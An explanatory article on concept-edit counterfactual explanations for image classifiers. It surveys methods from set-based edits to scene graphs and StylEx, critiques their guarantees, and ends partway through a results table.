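# Global concept edits as explanations of image classifier decisions

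## What it means to explain a classifier by adding or removing concepts

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a score for each label. To explain a label with a concept edit, a person names a recognisable thing, such as an object or a striped wing, and claims that the label would change if that thing were removed from the image, added to it or replaced. Researchers also combine such edits across many images to describe how a classifier separates two classes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. The technique is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of opaque models understandable to people.

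A classifier that has to choose between "stop" and "move" labels a photograph taken from a driver's seat "stop". Another car blocks the lane ahead. That car is the obvious explanation for the label, and one can test it by erasing the car, filling in the road behind it and running the classifier again. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on two classifiers. Human volunteers agreed that the label should become "move" once the car was gone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that takes both images and text, changed its label at that point. DenseNet-121, an older type of network trained on the two driving labels, switched only after six edits, which had also removed the pavement on the left and a building on the right. The car ahead is therefore a good explanation of Claude's decision on this photograph but a poor one of DenseNet's.

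### Counterfactuals and concept edits

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how an input would have to differ for the model to give another answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements for automated decisions about people. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 would have got it with an income of £45,000. In general form, the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned *p′* if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Many such statements can be true at once, and Wachter and colleagues prefer the one that requires the smallest change to the input, which they call the "closest possible world". A person can use the statement without understanding how the model works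 internally.

To find one for a model *f*, an input *x* and a desired answer *y′*, they search for a new input *x′* that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term is large when the model's answer is far from the desired one, and *d* measures how far the new input is from the original. The search raises λ until the answer is close enough to the target. The result depends heavily on the choice of *d*. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared distance on a model that predicts law students' grades, one of the "closest" students had a value of 0.3 for race, a variable that can only be 0 or 1.

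The variables in a photograph are pixels, but people don't reason about a street scene pixel by pixel. Concept edits instead change concepts, which are named objects, parts or attributes that a person can recognise in the image. In *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022) start with an "explanation dataset", a set of images with a list of the concepts in each. They allow a list to be edited by deleting a concept ("car"), inserting one ("pedestrian") or replacing one with another ("red light" with "green light").

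Replacing a concept can change a classifier's label even when removing it doesn't. In an example from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a network labels a photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing the road leaves the label unchanged, but replacing the road with a building changes the label to "apartment building", with only 22% confidence. The researchers made that edit in the network's internal representation of the image. Others edit the picture itself, or only the list of concepts. Editing the list doesn't require a new picture, but it also gives the classifier no new input.

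A local explanation covers the classifier's answer on one image, and it leaves out much of how the classifier decides. The classifier may still use traffic lights even if the explanation of one "stop" decision mentions only the car. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race mattered in an automated decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that it didn't. They expected large-scale statistics to be more useful than explanations of single decisions for uncovering systematic bias.

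A global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour over many images. With concept edits it usually takes the form of a ranking of the edits, or of the concepts in them, that move one class to another. Filandrianos and colleagues score each concept by counting how often the edits introduce it, subtracting how often they remove it, and dividing by the number of images. Their toy example has a classifier that separates bedrooms from veterinarians' offices and three images:

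- one with a cat and a dog, which already counts as a veterinarian's office and needs no edit
- one with an insect, where the edits insert a human and replace the insect with a cat
- one with a human and a sofa, where the edits replace the human with a cat and delete the sofa

"Cat" scores 2/3, and "insect" and "sofa" score −1/3 each. "Human" scores zero even though two of the four edits involve a human, because one insertion and one removal cancel.

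### Saliency maps and adversarial examples

Saliency maps, the more familiar way to explain an image classifier, highlight the regions that contributed most to its answer. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, show the limits of this approach with two seabirds. For a crested auklet, a saliency map may highlight the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak. But a red-faced cormorant shares many of those features, so the map doesn't explain why the classifier chose auklet *rather than* cormorant. Their counterfactual explanation singles out the beak, because the classifier would lean towards "cormorant" if the bird had a beak like the cormorant's.

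In the street scene, a saliency map that highlights the car ahead likewise shows where the evidence for "stop" lies, but not whether removing the car would change the decision. A red light further up the road might keep it at "stop". This is a reason to use saliency maps and counterfactuals together. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) describe counterfactuals as a complement to saliency-type methods.

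An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier return a different label. Wachter and colleagues observe that a standard definition, the smallest change to an image that alters its class, also describes a counterfactual. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes the searches for adversarial examples and counterfactuals as very similar. In the street scene, faint noise might change the label from "stop" to "move" with the car still in the lane. If *d* measures pixel differences, the noise is a better counterfactual than removing the car, because it changes the image far less. An explanation based on this noise would be true of the classifier but useless to anyone who wants to know what in the scene mattered.

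Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so a good counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original. Concept edits instead rely on measuring the size of a change by what the image means. *Choose your Data Wisely* (2023) takes up this proposal, and *Structure Your Data* (2024) credits Browne and Swift (2020) with a formal argument that meaning separates counterfactuals from adversarial images.

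The boundary is less clear in practice. On their project page, Spanos and colleagues use the term "adversarial example" for the heavily altered street scene that finally changed DenseNet's label to "move". That stretches the term, since anyone can see that a building is missing. But as with ordinary adversarial examples, the label changed for no reason a driver would recognise.

### The models and the data

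DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and combines local patterns into larger ones, layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much information each patch should take from every other patch. A large vision-language model (LVLM), such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, takes images and text as input and outputs text. One can use it as a classifier by listing the permitted labels and asking for one of them. Its answers can vary between runs, so Spanos and colleagues asked seven times per image and took the majority answer.

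Erasing a car convincingly takes a generative model, one that produces images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and the two improve by competing. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise, and makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. Some diffusion models can fill in a masked part of a photograph, such as the road where the car was. A generator can also work without a list of edits. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion process to search for small, realistic changes that alter a classifier's decision. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses concepts to guide the diffusion process.

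To compare edits, researchers need to know how far apart two concepts are. Many use WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from the specific to the general. Filandrianos and colleagues count steps through such a hierarchy. "Cat" is two steps from "dog", by way of "mammal", and four steps from "ant", so replacing a cat with an ant counts as a larger edit than replacing it with a dog.

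Six datasets recur in this work:

- COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes with the objects named and outlined.
- Visual Genome adds attributes and relations, so that each photograph comes with a scene graph, a description of objects joined by named relations such as "man – wearing – helmet".
- Places sorts photographs by type of scene, such as bedroom or kitchen.
- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) covers 200 bird species, many of them hard for a novice to tell apart, with the parts of each bird marked.
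- CLEVR-Hans3 consists of computer-made scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in three classes. Its makers planted misleading regularities in the training images, so the shortcuts a classifier might learn are known in advance.
- BDD100K, which Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, built from drivers' uploads, holds 100,000 driving videos of 40 seconds each.

The street scene comes from BDD100K, whose image tags cover weather, type of scene and time of day, but not whether the car should stop. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, added labels for this to 22,924 short clips of busy streets. Crowd workers marked which actions were possible and chose the reasons from a list of 21. The reasons for stopping are traffic lights, traffic signs and obstacles, with cars, people and riders listed separately. Xu and colleagues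 call the objects in these reasons "action-inducing". A typical scene has only a few, because drivers mostly ignore parked cars and pedestrians on the pavement.

### Two things an explanation can be faithful to

A list like that records how people distinguish stopping from moving, and "remove the car" fits it well, but that edit may not describe how a given classifier decides. An explanation can be faithful to the classifier, meaning that the label changes when someone makes the edit, or to the human distinction, meaning that people would give the same reason. It can also be faithful to both, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the street scene. Removing the car did not change DenseNet's label, even though people would give that reason, and the six edits that did change it were not reasons people would give.

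An accurate explanation of a classifier can be more valuable when it seems strange to people. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) examined the same DenseNet and found a case in which removing the red lights and adding motion blur changed the decision from "stop" to "move". Any driver would consider the red lights. Motion blur isn't a reason to drive on, but it plausibly comes from a car already moving, so a network could learn to use it as a cue from driving footage. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, gives the more familiar example of a network that may recognise a cow by its body or by the grassland behind it. Someone checking that network for faults needs to know whether it relies on the grassland.

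When the goal is teaching, an explanation has to capture both what the classifier responds to and a difference that a learner can see. Goyal and colleagues, for example, used a bird classifier that outperforms untrained people to help people learn the species. Because concept edits use a vocabulary of objects and attributes, they can produce a human-sounding explanation for any classifier, whether or not the classifier works that way. Spanos and colleagues object that earlier work on concept edits assumed, without evidence, that classifiers share people's understanding of a scene.

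Researchers disagree about which edits count as explanations. Some accept only changes that people can name and understand, and they compute these edits from descriptions of images. Others search the classifier's internal representation or its responses for the changes that affect it most, and leave people to interpret the result. A third group keeps the human vocabulary but insists on making each edit in the image itself and rerunning the classifier. Sceptics doubt that concepts are the right unit, since a classifier may depend on colour, texture or layout, which a list of objects leaves out. The disagreement depends largely on four factual questions: whether people tell categories apart by objects and attributes, whether classifiers change their answer at the same edit as people, whether totals over many images describe the classifier or only the images, and whether reading these explanations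 helps people predict what the classifier will do.

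## The case for edits written in human vocabulary

Some researchers accept an edit as an explanation only if people can name and understand the change. Kieran Browne and Ben Swift of the Australian National University made the theoretical argument for this view. Most of the methods come from one laboratory at the National Technical University of Athens, whose members include Giorgos Filandrianos, Edmund Dervakos, Angeliki Dimitriou and Giorgos Stamou. The group began in 2022 with lists of the concepts in each image, and later added the relations between objects, such as who is riding which bicycle.

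### Why the vocabulary matters

Browne and Swift (2020) observe in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples come from the same search, for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer. The search produces a useful sentence about income when the input is a loan application, but often only a faint, uninformative pattern of noise when the input is a photograph. Browne and Swift call this contrast "the explanatory divide" and look for a cause other than the mathematics, which is the same in both cases.

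Wachter and colleagues gave two accounts of how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples, and Browne and Swift reject both. In the first, the difference comes from how distance is measured. Most work on adversarial examples spreads tiny changes over many pixels, whereas Wachter and colleagues preferred a measure that concentrates the change in a few variables. Browne and Swift agree that a short list of changes makes a better explanation. But they point to an attack in which researchers visibly changed just one pixel and in most cases found a change that made the network misclassify the image. These changes explained nothing, even though each involved only a single pixel.

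The other account is that adversarial images are not "possible worlds", because they lie outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift answer that people see manipulated images all the time. Researchers have also printed adversarial images and photographed the prints with poor cameras, and the photographs still fooled classifiers. An attacker could also plant such an image.

A counterfactual explanation needs variables that mean something to the person who receives it, such as income, grade average or body-mass index. The redness of a single pixel has no such meaning. The variable doesn't have to be a proper basis for the decision. A counterfactual showing that race decided a job application still explains the decision, and it also gives a reason to disregard it. In an image, the features that make a picture look like a building are scattered over many pixels, and no search that changes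 pixels one by one or all together will isolate them. Browne and Swift conclude that "there can be no explanation without semantics", where semantics means the relation between a sign and what it stands for.

*Structure Your Data* overstates this argument by calling it a formal proof. Only the equivalence of the two searches is formal. Browne and Swift reach the claim about semantics by ruling out two rival accounts, so a third account could still overturn it. Their argument also makes meaning necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. For example, the six edits that changed DenseNet's label on the street scene were easy to name but were not reasons a driver would give.

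Browne and Swift suggest either giving the network meaningful inputs or finding meaning in its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its computation. They imagine explaining that the network would have labelled an image "car" rather than "building" if a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had been active at 0.87 instead of 0.32. In 2020 they thought nobody had shown that such neurons consistently exist, and they cited one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

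The Athens group instead attaches meaning to the images from outside, in descriptions that the classifier never receives. In *Choose your Data Wisely*, Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) borrow Browne and Swift's remark that a vector of pixel values and a vector of meaningful features are mathematically alike, and they conclude that one can search over the meaningful features rather than the pixels. This goes further than Browne and Swift did. A loan model takes meaningful features such as income as input, but a scene classifier takes only pixels, not words such as "bed". The descriptions ensure that a person will understand the edit, but the edit may not correspond to anything the classifier computes.

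Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model, so Dervakos and colleagues chose a method that needs only the model's outputs and therefore works on all such models. They also argue that concept edits turn errors of the explanation algorithm into errors in the data, which are easier to find. Their example is a classifier that separates labradors from golden retrievers. A saliency map would highlight the dog's body, but a viewer couldn't tell which feature of the body mattered or whether the map was wrong. If the explanation were instead that the coat has to be red for the label "labrador", someone would know to check whether the dataset has an uneven number of red-coated labradors.

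### The cost of an edit

The 2022 method of Filandrianos and colleagues needs an explanation dataset and a hierarchy of concepts. For COCO photographs, they automatically linked the existing object labels to WordNet. For the artificial scenes of CLEVR-Hans3, they built their own hierarchy of 4 × 3 × 3 × 9 = 324 concepts, one for each combination of shape, size, material and colour, any of which could be left unspecified. They placed "grey cube" under both "grey" and "cube".

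The size of an edit that replaces one concept with another is the number of steps on the shortest path between them in the hierarchy. The hierarchy's top concept, ⊤, covers everything. Deleting a concept means replacing it with ⊤, and inserting one means replacing ⊤ with it. In a toy hierarchy where cats are mammals and mammals are animals, inserting "animal" takes 1 step and inserting "cat" takes 3, so adding or removing a specific concept is a larger edit than adding or removing a general one.

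Under these rules, the path for a replacement is never longer than the paths for a deletion and an insertion combined, because it can always run through ⊤. The smallest edits therefore tend to keep the number of objects constant. Filandrianos and colleagues noticed this when they compared their method with FACE, an earlier method that works on pixels. FACE tended to move towards images with many objects. They admit that neither method's sequences of images were very intuitive in that test.

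The costs also depend on the hierarchy. Inserting "cat" costs more than inserting "animal" because "cat" has more levels above it, regardless of how much the cat matters in the picture. Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge that path length is not necessarily the best measure of similarity. Users can change the costs by hand, for example by assigning an infinite cost to the edit from "old" to "young", since nobody can carry it out.

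To compare two images, the method looks for the cheapest set of edits that turns one list of concepts into the other. Filandrianos and colleagues work through the change from {cat, insect} to {animal}, where insects, like mammals, sit directly under "animal". One of the two original concepts has to become "animal", and the other has to go. Four edits are relevant:

| Edit | Path in the hierarchy | Cost |
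|---|---|---|
| Replace cat with animal | cat → mammal → animal | 2 |
| Delete insect | insect → animal → ⊤ | 2 |
| Delete cat | cat → mammal → animal → ⊤ | 3 |
| Replace insect with animal | insect → animal | 1 |

The distance is the cheaper of the two combinations:

$$D(\{\text{cat}, \text{insect}\}, \{\text{animal}\}) = \min\{2 + 2,\; 3 + 1\} = 4$$

Both combinations cost 4, so the method could return either "replace the cat with an animal and delete the insect" or "delete the cat and replace the insect with an animal". A reader might take these as different explanations. The tie doesn't affect totals over many images, because either way the edits remove one cat and one insect and add one animal.

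Trying every pairing by hand becomes impossible with longer lists. Filandrianos and colleagues remove the concepts that both lists share, then link every remaining concept in one list to every remaining concept in the other and weight each link by distance. A standard algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total weight. This is fast for one pair of images. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, but they have to be compared only once for each dataset and hierarchy.

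### From costs to explanations

So far the classifier has played no part. Filandrianos and colleagues bring it in by preferring small changes in concepts that go with large changes in its output. For two images *a* and *b*, they define the significance of the change as

$$\sigma(a, b) = \frac{|F(x_a) - F(x_b)|}{D(C_a, C_b)}$$

where *x* stands for an image and *C* for its list of concepts, *F* is the classifier's output, and *D* is the edit distance between the two lists. They then treat the dataset as a map on which the images are places and the road from *a* to *b* has length 1/σ. For example, if two lists are 4 apart and the scores differ by 0.8, the road has length 5. If the lists are only 3 apart but the scores differ by 0.2, the length is 15. The explanation for an image is the set of edits along the shortest route from it to any image that already has the target label.

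They tried this on an existing classifier trained on Places to recognise types of scene. The explanation dataset came from COCO and consisted mostly of bedroom and restaurant pictures. It also included some that might be hard to classify, such as 10 images with a bed and a pizza and 170 with a bed and a dining table.

In one case, the only edit between an image labelled "bedroom" and one labelled "playhouse" was to add a child. The second image was also a bedroom, so its label was wrong. In another case, the edit between a "bedroom" and a "veterinarian's office" was to add a cat, and the second label was again wrong. These pairs suggest that the classifier relies too heavily on children and cats, so they would help someone debug it more than an edit that turned a real bedroom into a real kitchen.

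Some routes pass through intermediate images. To get from one "bedroom" image with two laptops to "computer room", the method first moved to an image with a person added, and then to one with more people and more laptops. A later version by Dervakos and colleagues goes straight to the target-label image with the lowest edit distance and doesn't use the classifier's scores.

A global explanation adds up the edits from many such routes. The user can restrict it to a region, meaning all the images whose lists contain a given kind of concept, such as an animal. Each concept *C* then gets an importance score:

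$$\text{Importance}(C) = \frac{(\text{edits that introduce } C) - (\text{edits that remove } C)}{\text{number of images in the region}}$$

A replacement counts as removing the old concept and introducing the new one. In the three-image example with bedrooms and veterinarians' offices, two edits introduce a cat and none removes one, so "cat" scores (2 − 0)/3. This example only illustrates the counting. In a real run, the dataset would have to contain images with the lists {human, cat} and {cat}, which the second and third images have after the edits.

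The denominator includes the image that already counted as a veterinarian's office and needed no edit. Without it, "cat" would score 1. The formula also gives the same score to a concept that no edit touches and to one that edits add and remove equally often. In the example, one edit adds a human and another removes one, and a ranking by importance would hide both changes. Reporting additions and removals separately would avoid this. The charts also score broader concepts, such as "home appliance" alongside "refrigerator", so one kind of object can take up several places in a ranking. What such totals show about real classifiers depends on the images as well as the formula.

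### Adding relations to the lists

A list of concepts records which things are in an image but not how they relate to each other. Dervakos and colleagues give the example of two photographs, one of a woman riding a motorbike (a driver) and one of a woman standing next to a parked motorbike (a pedestrian). Both can have the same list, {person, motorbike}. The edit distance between them is then zero, so the method returns an empty set of edits as its explanation of the difference between a driver and a pedestrian.

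Their repair folds each relation into the description of the object it starts from. Suppose an image shows a cat eating a fish that is in water. The plain list is {cat, fish, water}. Dervakos and colleagues instead write a set of sets, with one inner set for each object:

- {cat, eating a fish}
- {fish, in water}
- {water}

Edits can now add or remove "eating a fish" like any other concept. To compare two images, the method first computes the edit distance between every object in one image and every object in the other, using the matching procedure for plain lists. It then uses these distances as weights in a second matching, which pairs the objects in one image with those in the other.

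To test the repair, the researchers searched the web for photographs of people with motorbikes and bicycles. They found 190 in which someone was riding and 69 in which the vehicle was parked. They avoided cars because a relation such as "driving" would have revealed the class. A scene graph generator, a program that detects objects and the relations between them, produced the descriptions. In the edits from "pedestrian" to "driver", the most common addition was "ride wheeled vehicle", by a large margin, followed by "wear helmet". The removals included "wear hat".

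The researchers had sorted these photographs by hand, so there was no neural network to explain. The experiment shows that the repaired descriptions can express a difference that plain lists miss, but not that a trained classifier uses that difference.

A set of sets still loses information. Each inner set records what kind of thing its object relates to, but not which one. If an image contains one fish on a plate and another in a tank, "eating a fish" doesn't specify which fish the cat is eating. Sets also ignore repetition. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou et al., 2024) points out that the 2023 method would treat a picture of one cyclist like a picture of dozens.

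Their other criticism is less convincing. They show a motorcyclist without a helmet and argue that the set representation hides the missing helmet, which determines whether the riding is safe. But the 2023 description can include "wear helmet", and that concept was one of the main additions in the driver experiment. The criticism applies to lists that omit relations.

### Graphs and the problem of comparing them

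Dimitriou and colleagues keep the whole scene graph. Each object or attribute is a node, and each relation is an edge between two nodes, so ten cyclists are ten separate nodes and each helmet has an edge to its wearer. The distance between two images is the graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of inserting, deleting and replacing nodes and edges to turn one graph into the other. The costs still come from path lengths in WordNet.

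Graph edit distance is NP-hard, so no known method computes it exactly and stays fast as the graphs grow. With plain lists, matching "man" to "woman" adds the same amount to the distance however the other concepts are matched. In a graph, that match also affects which edges line up, so an exact search has to explore combinations of matches. Its running time can grow exponentially, and finding one explanation among *N* graphs requires *N* − 1 such comparisons.

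Dervakos and colleagues had adopted sets of sets partly to avoid this cost. Dimitriou and colleagues instead train a graph neural network to estimate which graphs are close. It works in four steps:

1. Every node starts with a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its label, taken from a standard collection of word vectors called GloVe.
2. Each layer of the network combines the numbers of a node with those of its neighbours, so that "man" ends up with different numbers when it is linked to "bike" than when it is linked to "sofa".
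3. The network averages over all the nodes to get one vector *h* for the whole graph.
4. In training, two identical copies of the network process a pair of graphs, and the training adjusts them so that the squared distance between the two vectors approaches the edit distance:

$$\lVert h_A - h_B \rVert_2^2 \approx \text{GED}(G_A, G_B)$$

After training, the method compares the original image's graph vector with those of images that have a different label, and picks the graph with the most similar vector. It then computes the graph edit distance once, for that pair, to get the list of edits.

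The training still needs known distances for many pairs. For each set of 500 scene graphs from Visual Genome, the researchers used about 70,000 of the roughly 125,000 possible pairs. They computed these distances with a faster approximate algorithm, so the network's training targets are themselves approximate. They tried three network designs, and the simplest, a graph convolutional network, came closest to the target distances. They attributed this to the small size of the graphs, where a node's immediate neighbours carry most of the information. *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2024) compares a wider range of graph-learning algorithms for the same task.

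The main comparison covers the graph method, the concept sets of Dervakos and colleagues, and a white-box method that Vandenhende and colleagues published in 2022, which exchanges matching regions between two images. The figures are the average number of edits per explanation, and lower is better:

| Method | CUB birds | Visual Genome, densely linked scenes | Visual Genome, random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
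| Graph network | 10.5 | 12.11 | 19.72 |
| Concept sets | 11.73 | 12.2 | 19.67 |
| Region exchange | 13.13 | – | – |

On CUB, the graph method needs about one fewer edit than concept sets and between two and three fewer than region exchange. CUB has no scene graphs, so the researchers built them from its annotations, with the bird in the centre and edges linking it to its parts and each part to its colour, shape and pattern. Concept sets sometimes led to a picture with extra birds or with only part of the bird in view, and both require unnecessary edits. When people in the group's survey had a preference, most preferred the graph method's choices.

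The CUB result is weaker support for using relations than it appears. The researchers counted every method's edits with graph edit distance, which they had trained their own network to reproduce. The graph method also needed fewer node edits than concept sets (6.16 against 8.07) but more edge edits (4.34 against 3.66).

On Visual Genome, the two methods are practically tied, although its scenes contain far more varied relations. The concept sets in this comparison didn't include relations, because Dimitriou and colleagues gave Dervakos's method relations only in the driver experiment. Adding the full structure of the scene changed the average number of edits by less than 0.1. When the two methods chose different images, the total edit cost of the graph method's choice was 5% lower on the densely linked scenes and 3% lower on the random ones.

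The evidence for using graphs on these photographs is therefore mainly individual examples. In one, the graph method found another picture of a man *on* a board in water, not just one containing a man and a board. In another, it matched a dish to a pizza because of how the toppings were arranged, whereas concept sets matched it to an image with similar ingredients.

The network is also far from a perfect substitute for the distance it estimates. On CUB, its first choice matched the reference choice 19% of the time, compared with 2% for each of the other methods. On Visual Genome, it matched 25% of the time for the densely linked scenes and 21% for the random ones, while concept sets matched 25% and 20% of the time. A different choice can still be good if several images are about equally close, but the explanation a user sees will often not be the one with the fewest or smallest edits.

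The network also saves little time at first. Computing all the distances for CUB took 46,220 seconds, and training the network took 32,691. On the Visual Genome sets, the saving was about 14%. Once the network is trained, each retrieval takes a fraction of a second.

The totals can also be computed for graphs by counting triples instead of single concepts. Each triple is made up of two concepts and the relation between them. For the parakeet auklet and the least auklet, two species of seabird, the edits delete the triple "beak – shape – specialized" and add "beak – shape – cone". A triple like this is more useful to a reader than the word "cone" alone, which could describe any part of the bird.

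### Choosing a level of detail

The Athens group's most recent framework, *U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026), combines the three earlier approaches and lets the user choose a representation according to the data and computing power available. The simplest level compares sets of single concepts and gives broad explanations. The middle level uses sets of sets for simple relations, and the most detailed level uses complete graphs.

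The graph level has two modes. The transductive mode, which the researchers recommend for precision, uses the supervised network from 2024 and trains it on the same collection of graphs that it will later search. The inductive mode can handle graphs that were not in the training data. It uses a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph into a short vector and learns by trying to reconstruct the graph from it. Because the graph itself is the training target, nobody has to compute edit distances in advance. *SCENIR*, a 2025 paper on finding similar images through their scene graphs, also uses a graph autoencoder to avoid needing labelled training pairs.

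Dimitriou and colleagues tested U-CECE on CUB and Visual Genome, with human surveys and with LVLMs as judges. They report that the images it retrieved at the graph level were equivalent in meaning to those chosen by exact graph edit distance, and that the judges often preferred them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a fast method, but it also casts doubt on the standard by which the group had ranked its earlier methods. If people often prefer an image that is not the closest by graph edit distance, a method with fewer edits doesn't necessarily give the better explanation, and the small differences in edit counts between sets and graphs matter even less.

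All three levels require descriptions of the images. Filandrianos and colleagues called this the apparent drawback of their framework in 2022, and proposed either automatic descriptions or, for fields such as medicine, descriptions by experts. Dervakos and colleagues have in mind a set of X-rays that doctors have annotated in standard terms. Automatic descriptions are cheaper but less reliable. When Dimitriou and colleagues repeated the driver experiment with automatically generated scene graphs, the generator's errors made some edits vague, though a second pipeline, which wrote captions and turned them into graphs, produced broadly similar results. With either kind of description, the edits can't reveal a cue that the vocabulary leaves out, such as lighting, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

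### The edited image remains untested

The main objection to these methods is that nobody runs the classifier on the edited image. "Add a child" compares two existing photographs, one labelled "bedroom" and the other "playhouse". The child is the only difference between their object lists, but the photographs also differ in wallpaper, camera angle, brightness and other things that COCO's object labels leave out. Any of these could have caused the change of label. Testing whether the child did would require adding a child to the first photograph and running the classifier again.

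Dervakos and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates wild from domestic animals. For a picture of an animal in a forest, the explanation is to replace the forest with a bedroom. They acknowledge that there is no way to know whether the classifier would then label the picture "domestic animal", because "we do not have a way to edit the pixels of the image".

Their conclusion nevertheless describes the explanations as guaranteed to be valid, feasible and minimal. These guarantees are narrower than they sound. The explanations are valid in that the *retrieved* image has the target label, which is true by construction. They are minimal only among the images in the dataset. If the nearest "playhouse" differs from a bedroom in twelve ways, the explanation has twelve edits, even if one would have been enough. On Visual Genome the average was between 12 and 20 edits, and the method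 does not separate the edits that matter to the classifier from those that only distinguish two photographs.

The classifier's influence on the result is also small. In the 2023 version, it only determines which images have the target label. Suppose one classifier recognises bedrooms by their beds and another by their soft lighting. If both give the same label to every image in the dataset, they receive the same explanations. The explanations can differ only if the dataset includes images on which the classifiers disagree, such as brightly lit bedrooms or softly lit restaurants. Following the advice to choose the data wisely therefore requires including images in which the usual cues do not occur together, as well as annotating the data accurately. The pictures of beds with pizzas that Filandrianos and colleagues included are a step in that direction.

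Even a tested counterfactual can mislead people who generalise from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a loan applicant who learns that another $10,000 in the bank would have led to approval. The applicant will naturally assume that a larger increase would also work, and that the advice will still hold if other details change. Both assumptions can be false when the model's decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal, has a complicated shape. Concept edits rely on the second assumption from the start, because anyone who reads "add a child" as a fact about the original bedroom assumes that the effect holds despite all the unlisted differences between the two photographs. This assumption needs evidence because deep image classifiers are complex models.

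Defenders of the approach can reasonably reply that the edits should be treated as hypotheses. Dervakos and colleagues suggest that a user who reads the forest explanation could collect pictures of wild animals in bedrooms and see whether the classifier mislabels them. A list of edits is useful for this because the user can read in words what to look for. Dervakos and colleagues also repeated their bedroom analysis with a second dataset to check whether the pattern came from the images or the classifier.

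Another advantage of retrieving an image over altering one is that the end point is always a real photograph. Dimitriou and colleagues give the example of a grey catbird that, according to the region-exchange method, needed only a striped wing to become a mockingbird. They checked the annotations and found that no mockingbird had the catbird's combination of eye-ring and grey breast, so the altered bird would have been unlike any mockingbird in the data. Retrieval protects the explanation from such impossible combinations of features and from adversarial noise, but it doesn't establish which of the bird's features changed the label.

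Dervakos and colleagues ended their paper with a plan to test the edits by applying them with generative models and feeding the resulting images to the classifier. Spanos and colleagues, from the same laboratory, now do this with a diffusion model.

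## The case for letting the classifier determine the edits

Edits computed from annotated images can't reveal a cue that the annotations leave out. Some researchers therefore start by searching for the changes that most affect the classifier's output, then show these changes as pictures for people to name.

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, give a practical reason for letting the classifier determine the edits. In fields such as medical imaging, people may not know which visual attributes matter, or may have no labelled examples of them. Lang and colleagues also stress that they want to explain what a classifier has learned, including its biases, rather than what truly separates the classes. Their method runs the classifier on each altered image, unlike the methods that retrieve an existing photograph.

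### A generator built around one classifier

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates each image from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Earlier researchers had noticed that a single coordinate often controls a single visible attribute. But an ordinary GAN is trained without the classifier, so it may not learn the details that affect the classifier's decisions. If a GAN trained on retinal photographs never generates the signs of a disease, changing its coordinates can't show how a classifier responds to them.

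StylEx therefore brings the classifier into the GAN's training, while the classifier itself stays fixed:

1. An encoder compresses a photograph *x* into a vector *w*.
2. The classifier's output on the photograph, *C(x)*, joins *w*, and together they determine the style coordinates.
3. The generator draws a new version of the photograph, *x′*, from those coordinates.
4. The classifier processes *x′* as well, and the training adjusts the encoder and generator to reduce the sum of four penalties:

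$$L = L_{adv} + L_{reg} + L_{rec} + L_{cls}$$

The first penalty is high when the GAN's second network can distinguish generated images from real photographs, and the second penalty keeps the generator's response to its inputs smooth. *L*<sub>rec</sub> measures how much the new version, *x′*, differs from the original, *x*. *L*<sub>cls</sub> measures how much the classifier's outputs on the two images differ, so it penalises the generator for leaving out a detail the classifier relies on.

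After training, a search called AttFind looks for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's score. For the target label "cat", it starts with images that the classifier labels "dog". It raises and lowers one coordinate at a time, redraws the image and records the change in the "cat" score. It then averages the changes over all the images and discards any coordinate that increases the average score both when raised and when lowered. AttFind selects the remaining coordinate with the largest average effect and sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect. It repeats the search on the other images until it has enough coordinates or no images are left. Setting images aside gives a coordinate that affects only some images a better chance of being selected.

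The list is a global explanation, but the same coordinates can also explain a single image. One way is to show the coordinates that have the largest effect on that image. For one person labelled "old", these differed from the coordinates with the largest average effect over the dataset. Another way is to combine coordinates, adding the most influential remaining one at each step until the label flips. For one leaf labelled "sick", three changes flipped the label together, but none did alone, so a method that tried only single edits would have found nothing.

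Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on classifiers with at least 95% accuracy. For each of 1,000 random images, they changed up to ten of the top attributes and checked whether the label flipped. They then repeated the test with a GAN trained without the classifier:

| Classifier | StylEx | GAN trained without the classifier |
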